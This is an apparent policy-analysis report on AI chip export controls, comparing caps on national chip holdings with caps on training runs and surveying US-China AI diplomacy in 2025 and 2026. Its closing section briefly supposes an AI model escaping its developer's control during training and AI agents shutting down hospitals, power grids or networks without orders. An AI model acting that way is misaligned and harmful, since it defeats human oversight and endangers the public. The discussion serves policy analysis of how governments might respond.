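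The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) criticised the "country-by-country quota system" for covering mainstream computing products regardless of their use. The industry had an obvious interest in objecting, but the point applies to any limit on hardware, since a hospital's chips and an AI developer's chips count against the same allowance. The exemption for small orders would have spared most hospitals, but it would also have let more chips in uncounted.

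These protests were much more about the chip quota than the control on weights, possibly because few models had passed 10^26 FLOP at the time, so the control affected only a handful of developers. The lack of protest about that control is weak evidence of how governments would react to a limit that forbade the training itself.

### The rescission and the Gulf deals

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with other countries. The government did not claim that smuggling had stopped being a problem. On the same day it issued guidance that, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations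 for Companies*, gave companies more responsibility for keeping chips away from US adversaries.

The change also allowed larger deals with countries that the cap would have restricted. President Trump visited the Gulf that week, and news agencies reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Even counting each chip as only one H100, that would have been at least ten times the national cap every year. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each approval amounted to more than 80,000 H100-equivalents. The approvals still limited quantity, but the government negotiated the limits with each buyer instead of publishing one number for everyone.

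Meanwhile the government began to promote exports. An executive order of July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) created a programme to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad. *Promoting the Stack*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the programme as in some ways an alternative to the Diffusion Rule, though one that only promotes exports.

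The Diffusion Rule had moved an older licence requirement, covering Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, into its new worldwide system. After the rescission, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the bureau confirmed only in June 2026 that the requirement still applied.

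### A ratio for sales to China

China was in the most restricted group under the Diffusion Rule, but it soon gained access to better chips. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

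The rule that followed in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for chips as a result, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The rule also limits a company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped of that product for use in the United States.

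If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China, subject to approval. That is ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland by default. Those 500,000 chips would also add about 40 percent to the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had obtained legally by the end of 2025.

The stated purpose was to keep China's computing capabilities below those of the United States, so this limit resembles the naval ratio of the 1920s. But Japan negotiated its 60 percent in a treaty that also fixed the American total, whereas the 50 percent limit rises whenever American customers buy more. It also applies separately to each product and does not count smuggled chips or chips made by Huawei.

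### The rule on remote access

Limits on buying chips do not stop anyone from renting them. Until late 2026 a Chinese company could use a large number of American chips through a data centre in, say, Malaysia, without importing any of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the aim was to stop customers from using foreign data centres to get around existing export limits. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for all AI.)

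Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, enough to finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in 39 days or a 10^25 FLOP run in just over a year. A data centre that later exceeds this limit also needs a licence, and existing providers have 90 days to obtain one.

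According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. The definition covers sites that work as a unified whole, including through digital links. Whether it also covers sites that only the customer connects is important, because a company renting 750 H100s at each of ten separate sites could use low-communication training to finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about six weeks, allowing for some lost efficiency.

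The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts people see. This sensibly spares ordinary businesses, but it requires somebody to know what the chips are computing. For now data-centre companies have that task, and they have to investigate their customers but cannot reliably inspect those customers' workloads.

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers would divert them to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, 18 months after its removal was announced. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip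 Rule* (2026).

The table shows what happened to limits on quantity over this period.

| Date | Measure | Limit on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | About 50,000 H100s per middle-group country, with large exceptions |
| November 2025 | Approvals for G42 and Humain | 35,000 GB300 chips for each company |
| January 2026 | H200-class sales to China and Macau | Half of US shipments of the same product |
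| November 2026 | Remote access for Chinese customers | Licence needed above about 760 H100s, but no fixed maximum |
| November 2026 | Sales to five more countries | Licence needed, but no fixed maximum |

Quantity limits returned, but the published rules no longer set a fixed total for any country. The government can still refuse a sale, and without a fixed total it is free to favour some buyers and change its mind about others.

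### How a treaty cap would differ

The governments in the middle group had no part in setting their cap and received no promise that anyone else would accept one. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 34 times the default cap for a whole country. The governments' protests are therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a limit that also bound the United States and China. The protests do suggest that governments care about their rank as well as their number of chips. Negotiators who sorted states into tiers would probably face the same complaint, although a single equal cap would give India and Malta the same limit.

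In the United States, however, a treaty with a low cap on chip holdings would probably meet stronger opposition from American companies than the Diffusion Rule did. The rule would have reduced their foreign sales but let them own as many chips as they liked at home, whereas a low cap would make them give up chips they already had. In return, the government would get a limit on China's chips, which the Diffusion Rule did not offer. Such a treaty would also weaken Microsoft's and Oracle's argument that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, provided that China enforced the limit on its own manufacturers.

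The episode doesn't show whether a national cap can be verified. The bureau planned to add up the licences it had granted, without counting the chips a country already had or sending inspectors to look for others. It abandoned the plan before the first compliance date. An agreement between rivals would need those inspections. It might last longer than a regulation that one administration can issue and the next can drop, but it would be much harder to adopt.

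The closest parallel is the MIRI draft's default ban on selling AI chips to states outside the agreement, since suppliers would again be limiting buyers who had not agreed to it. Members could expect protests from friendly governments that had not joined and lobbying from their own chip companies. A government under that pressure might start granting exceptions, as the United States did in the Gulf.

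## Which limit would chip-rich and chip-poor states prefer?

A government's view of either cap would depend largely on how many chips its country has and whether it expects its share to grow. One country now has most of the world's AI chips, and its share is still growing.

### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI's newest national estimates, published in October 2026, put the United States' share of the world's new AI computing power at 72 percent since 2022 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of its AI computing power, because it relies more on slower chips. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, since almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. Epoch AI's database of chip imports also uses domestic production figures,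 according to its *Geopolitics of AI*.

The table compares these shares with two other sets. The figures for everyone else are what remains after subtracting the American and Chinese shares, and the American figure in the last row is also a remainder.

| Source | What it measures | US | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computing power, from customs records | 72% | 10% | 18% |
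| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Speed of known clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Europe 2031 | Assumed shares in 2031 | 69% | 15% | 16% |

China's share may not have fallen between the first two estimates. Epoch AI based the 2025 figures on a list of clusters, and the website *US vs China* notes that this list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share at about 11 percent, measured by the power its chips draw, and assumes that Europe will have only 5 percent in 2031.

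Smuggling makes China's share more uncertain. If the customs-based figures missed all of the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought in, the true share would be about 13 percent. Estimates of the world total also differ, with 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and 20.2 million in the Epoch AI data used earlier. The stock has grown a lot since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of more than 60 giant data centres, with only three of the top 60 in China. All the counted sites together equal about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world's deployed computing power, which implies a world total of about 44 million. That total may be too high because some of the sites were still under construction.

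Some published rankings are wrong. One on the data site Voronoi lists the United Arab Emirates as having more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. For that to be true, each chip would have to be over 120 times as fast as an H100, but Nvidia's B200 is about 2.25 times as fast.

The comparisons below assume a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with 15 million in the United States, 2 million in China and 3 million elsewhere.

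### Three forms of holdings cap

A treaty could give every state the same ceiling, freeze each state at its present level, or fix shares by negotiation, as the naval treaties did. The table shows how each option would affect the two largest holders. The 5 to 3 ratio is the one Japan accepted for battleships.

| Form of cap | United States (H100s) | China (H100s) | US stock compared with China's |
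|---|---|---|---|
| None (end of 2025) | 15 million | 2 million | 7.5 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 80,000 | 80,000 (loses 99.5%) | 80,000 (loses 96%) | Equal |
| Equal ceiling of 2 million | 2 million (loses 87%) | 2 million | Equal |
| Freeze | 15 million | 2 million | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 to 3, US keeps its stock | 15 million | Up to 9 million | 5 to 3, once China catches up |
| 5 to 3, China keeps its stock | 3.3 million (loses 78%) | 2 million | 5 to 3 |

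Only the ceiling of 80,000 H100s is low enough to make a run of 10^27 FLOP take a year. Under every other cap in the table, China could complete that run in about 15 days or less. The United States could complete it in two days with 15 million H100s. These caps would constrain the balance of computing power, but they would not prevent large training runs unless the treaty also capped runs and inspectors checked workloads.

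If a freeze applied to the number of chips, China could raise its share of computing power from 10 percent towards 18 percent by replacing its slow chips with faster ones, which a freeze on total speed would prevent. The United States would therefore have a political reason to want a limit on total speed, in addition to the technical reason that faster chips would not weaken such a limit.

The effect of a cap would also depend on whether the treaty counted chips by location or by owner. If it counted them by location, the large American cloud companies could get around a low equal ceiling by moving chips overseas. A ceiling of 100,000 H100s for each of the 193 members of the United Nations would allow 19.3 million in total, nearly the whole stock at the end of 2025. States with few chips could then charge rent for their unused allowances. If the treaty counted chips by owner, moving them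 overseas would not lower the American count.

An equal ceiling for every state allows populous states fewer chips per person. If negotiators instead divided 20 million H100s by population, India, with nearly 18 percent of the world's people, would receive about 3.5 million and the United States less than a million. India could reasonably call that division fair, but the United States would almost certainly refuse it.

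### How five kinds of state might rank the limits

The next table ranks the options from 1 (most acceptable) to 4 (least acceptable), assuming each state must accept one. The run cap is 10^27 FLOP and the equal ceiling is 2 million H100s. Under the agreed ratio, the United States keeps its current stock of chips, China may build a stock up to three fifths as large, and other states negotiate shares somewhat above what they have now. No government has stated a position on these choices, so every rank is an inference.

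| Kind of state | Run cap | Equal ceiling | Freeze | Agreed ratio | Basis for the inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (United States) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Its stated aim of keeping its lead; its companies' investments |
| Rival short of foreign chips (China) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Its objections to US dominance; its plans for its own chips |
| Chip-rich hosts (Gulf states) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Their plans to import more chips |
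| Chip-poor states (India, Brazil) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Their small stocks |
| Chip suppliers (Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Their income from chip sales |

For the United States, the choice between a run cap and a freeze is close. A freeze would preserve its lead over China without exposing what its chips compute. A run cap would give up part of that lead, because China could train models as large as the best American ones. But the American share is still growing, so under a freeze the United States would also lose future gains. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. American companies have invested on the assumption that they can keep buying chips. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026),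 argues that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, and anyone who accepts this would dislike a freeze.

China would lose the most from a freeze. It would be stuck with a stock less than a seventh of the American one, at a time when export controls have held it back. Its chipmakers would also lose their growing home market. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If that is right, China is giving up computing power now to depend less on American suppliers later, and a freeze would stop it before it reached that goal.

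An equal ceiling on chip holdings would end the American lead without requiring China to give up any chips, but the United States is very unlikely to agree to it. China's realistic choice is between a fixed ratio of chip holdings and a cap on individual training runs. China might well prefer the run cap, because its chip industry could keep growing. The run cap ranks below the ratio here because it would leave the United States with far more chips for inference and would require foreign inspectors to check how Chinese chips were being used.

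The Gulf states want to host large data centres, mostly for foreign companies. A cap on training runs would let them continue, since inference and smaller training runs would still need data centres. A freeze on chip holdings would come before they had received most of the chips they hope to import. An equal ceiling of 2 million would leave them room to grow, but one of 80,000 would not, because the approvals for G42 and Humain in November 2025 already allow each company slightly more than that.

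India and Brazil would slightly prefer an equal ceiling on each country's chip holdings to a cap on training runs. The ceiling would give them some standing and perhaps cheaper hardware. The United States would have to give up 13 million H100-equivalents, and its companies might sell some of them to buyers in countries with unused allowances. But customers in India and Brazil also rely on American data centres, so they could lose services in the meantime.

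A freeze would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep nuclear weapons and asked everyone else to do without them. India considered the treaty discriminatory and never joined, but most other states did, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. Guaranteed access to AI models over the internet might similarly persuade some chip-poor states to accept a freeze, if they trusted the chip owners not to cut them off.

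Suppliers care more about future sales than their own stocks. If chips last about five years, a freeze would leave the industry replacing roughly a fifth of the world's stock each year. The stock about tripled in 2025, so new chips made up two thirds of it by the end of the year. A freeze would therefore cut sales by about 70 percent, and by more at first because most chips are still new. A run cap would reduce demand for training chips, but buyers would still want chips for inference. Under an agreed ratio, suppliers could sell China several million chips if the United States relaxed its export controls.

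The suppliers grouped in one row also differ from each other. South Korea wants to develop AI itself, while the Dutch company ASML sells chipmaking machines rather than chips. Taiwan may feel safer because so many countries depend on its factories, and a sharp fall in production could weaken that protection.

### Is a run cap the easier bargain?

In this ranking, the run cap is first or second for four kinds of state and last for none. A freeze is last for every state except the leader, which ranks an equal ceiling last. This supports the view that states could agree to a run cap more easily. The argument for this view is that chip-poor states would give up training runs they could not afford anyway, while chip-rich states would keep the hardware that earns them money.

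The first half of that argument depends on the size of the run cap. A country with 50,000 H100s would need about 19 months for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so a ban above that size would barely affect it. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same country would lose runs it could complete in less than a day. An Indian developer that wanted to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including a lot of text in Indian languages, would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would forbid the run. American developers could meanwhile keep using the larger models they had already trained. A low run cap would thus preserve the lead of those who trained early, much as a freeze on chip holdings would preserve the lead of those who bought early. Anyone can download many of the existing models, which reduces that lead, but few governments would want to depend on them permanently.

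Under a limit on training runs, chip-rich states would keep their hardware but undergo most of the inspections. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would need to examine about 1,100 chips a year in the United States, 150 in China and three in a country with 50,000 H100s for a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^27 FLOP. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the American figure rises to about 115,000. The countries with the most secrets in their data centres would therefore have to open them most often. Negotiators could not solve this by exempting those countries, because they are the ones able to carry out the largest runs.

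A holdings cap would avoid the need for workload inspections only if it were low enough that counting chips sufficed, and the United States is very unlikely to give up the more than 99 percent of its chips that this would require. It could more easily accept a freeze or a 5-to-3 ratio, but both sides would then need workload inspections as well as chip counts. At any level the leading states might plausibly accept, a holdings cap would therefore not be much simpler to inspect than a limit on training runs.

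A holdings cap might still appeal to a government that cared more about the military balance than about any particular model. It could compare the two countries' chip stocks without learning what its rival computed. A freeze would assure the United States that China could not overtake it in hardware, and a ratio would assure China that the United States could not pull further ahead. Neither government has shown interest in exchanging these assurances.

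### What governments said in 2026

No government appears to have proposed an international cap on chip holdings or on training runs. The most prominent call for a slowdown came from a company, Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, published the essay describing the sudden acceleration of AI progress on 12 September. He proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. He stresses that this does not mean halting training.

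Amodei (2026) followed in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to keep AI from taking over its own improvement completely. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and says the United States should keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China.

Slower model development combined with continued limits on China's chips would suit the country with the most chips. China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic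 competes with Chinese models. These objections concern the unequal treatment of China more than slowing down, so they don't show that China would reject a limit that applied equally to both countries.

President Trump did not take up the proposal for binding limits. On 29 September he met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises his terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Six of the companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. At the same summit Xi Jinping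 asked the United States and China to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had called for shared rules and technical standards in July, but he did not specify a limit on computation.

Other leaders have asked for more. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a compact on human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks. A week earlier António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world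 to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could eventually include a cap, but neither call specified one.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made some progress on a much narrower agenda. When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments confirming this in nearly identical words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China called dialogue with the United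 States an "important pathway".

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials kept export controls out of the preparatory talks. With export controls excluded, a holdings cap would be very hard to discuss, because China could not sensibly negotiate a total while the United States remained free to decide how many chips China could buy. A run cap would not require the two sides to settle chip sales first, which is another reason it might reach the agenda sooner.

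On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the planned exchanges include no commitment to slow AI development.

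The main result reported since then is from the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen, where, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI. That would restrict how armed forces use their models, but not how many chips they have or how large a model they train. EconoTimes notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not describe a specific safety mechanism, so the two governments may not consider the agreement equally important. Neither has announced a way to verify it.

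### The case that neither cap is acceptable now

The United States and China both have reason to think that waiting will improve their position. The United States is acquiring a larger share of new computing power than it has of the existing stock. China expects its own chip industry to improve, and Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share will rise to 15 percent. They cannot both be right about the trend, but each would resist a freeze as long as it believed its own forecast. A ratio would be hard to agree on for the same reason, because each side would bargain on the basis of the stock it expected to have in a few years.

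A run cap would face a different objection. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, a cap that let Chinese developers catch up in model size would make the United States less safe, even if China complied fully. Chinese officials could reasonably have the same worry about American models. Each government would also have to trust its rival's inspectors near its most valuable data centres, and the two have not yet shown that they can manage a simple reporting channel.

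The political conditions are fragile too. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless extended. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, but they have much easier subjects to discuss, such as farm exports.

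### Could a serious incident change this?

The July attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, but governments responded to it, and Amodei gives it as one of two reasons for proposing a slowdown. Within three months, six companies had signed the White House accord, and Washington and Beijing had agreed on their incident channel. Other events and public pressure contributed, so nobody can say how much the attack mattered, but it did not lead either government to propose a cap.

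A more damaging event might lead states to agree on limits. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 took the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and it quickly led to two measures that needed no inspectors on the other side's territory. The two countries agreed on a direct communications link the following June, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. Limits on the total number of missile launchers took until 1972. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the new AI channel to the Cold War link, although this time the channel has come before any crisis.

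After an AI disaster, a run cap would also be quicker to introduce than a holdings cap. Governments could order the few companies capable of very large runs to stop them within days, and begin inspections later. Registering chips and moving or dismantling them would take months. Until inspections began, each government would have to trust the other to comply, but both might accept the risk of cheating for a short time if they feared another accident more.

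States' preferences would depend largely on what had gone wrong. If a new model had escaped its developer's control during training, a ban on larger runs would be an obvious response. If agents built on an existing model had shut down hospitals or power grids, a cap on training runs would not affect the copies already in use, and governments would be more likely to restrict access to chips or switch some of them off. Chip-poor states could suffer as much as anyone from such an attack, so they would have a strong reason to demand limits on the countries that host most of the agents.

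An incident could also make agreement harder. If Chinese models disabled American networks, officials in Washington would first ask whether Beijing had ordered it. They might decide to build more data centres for defence, and China might do the same after an American accident. The incident channel could help a government explain that its models had acted without orders. But the two sides have not said publicly which incidents they would report, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to Berkowitz and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
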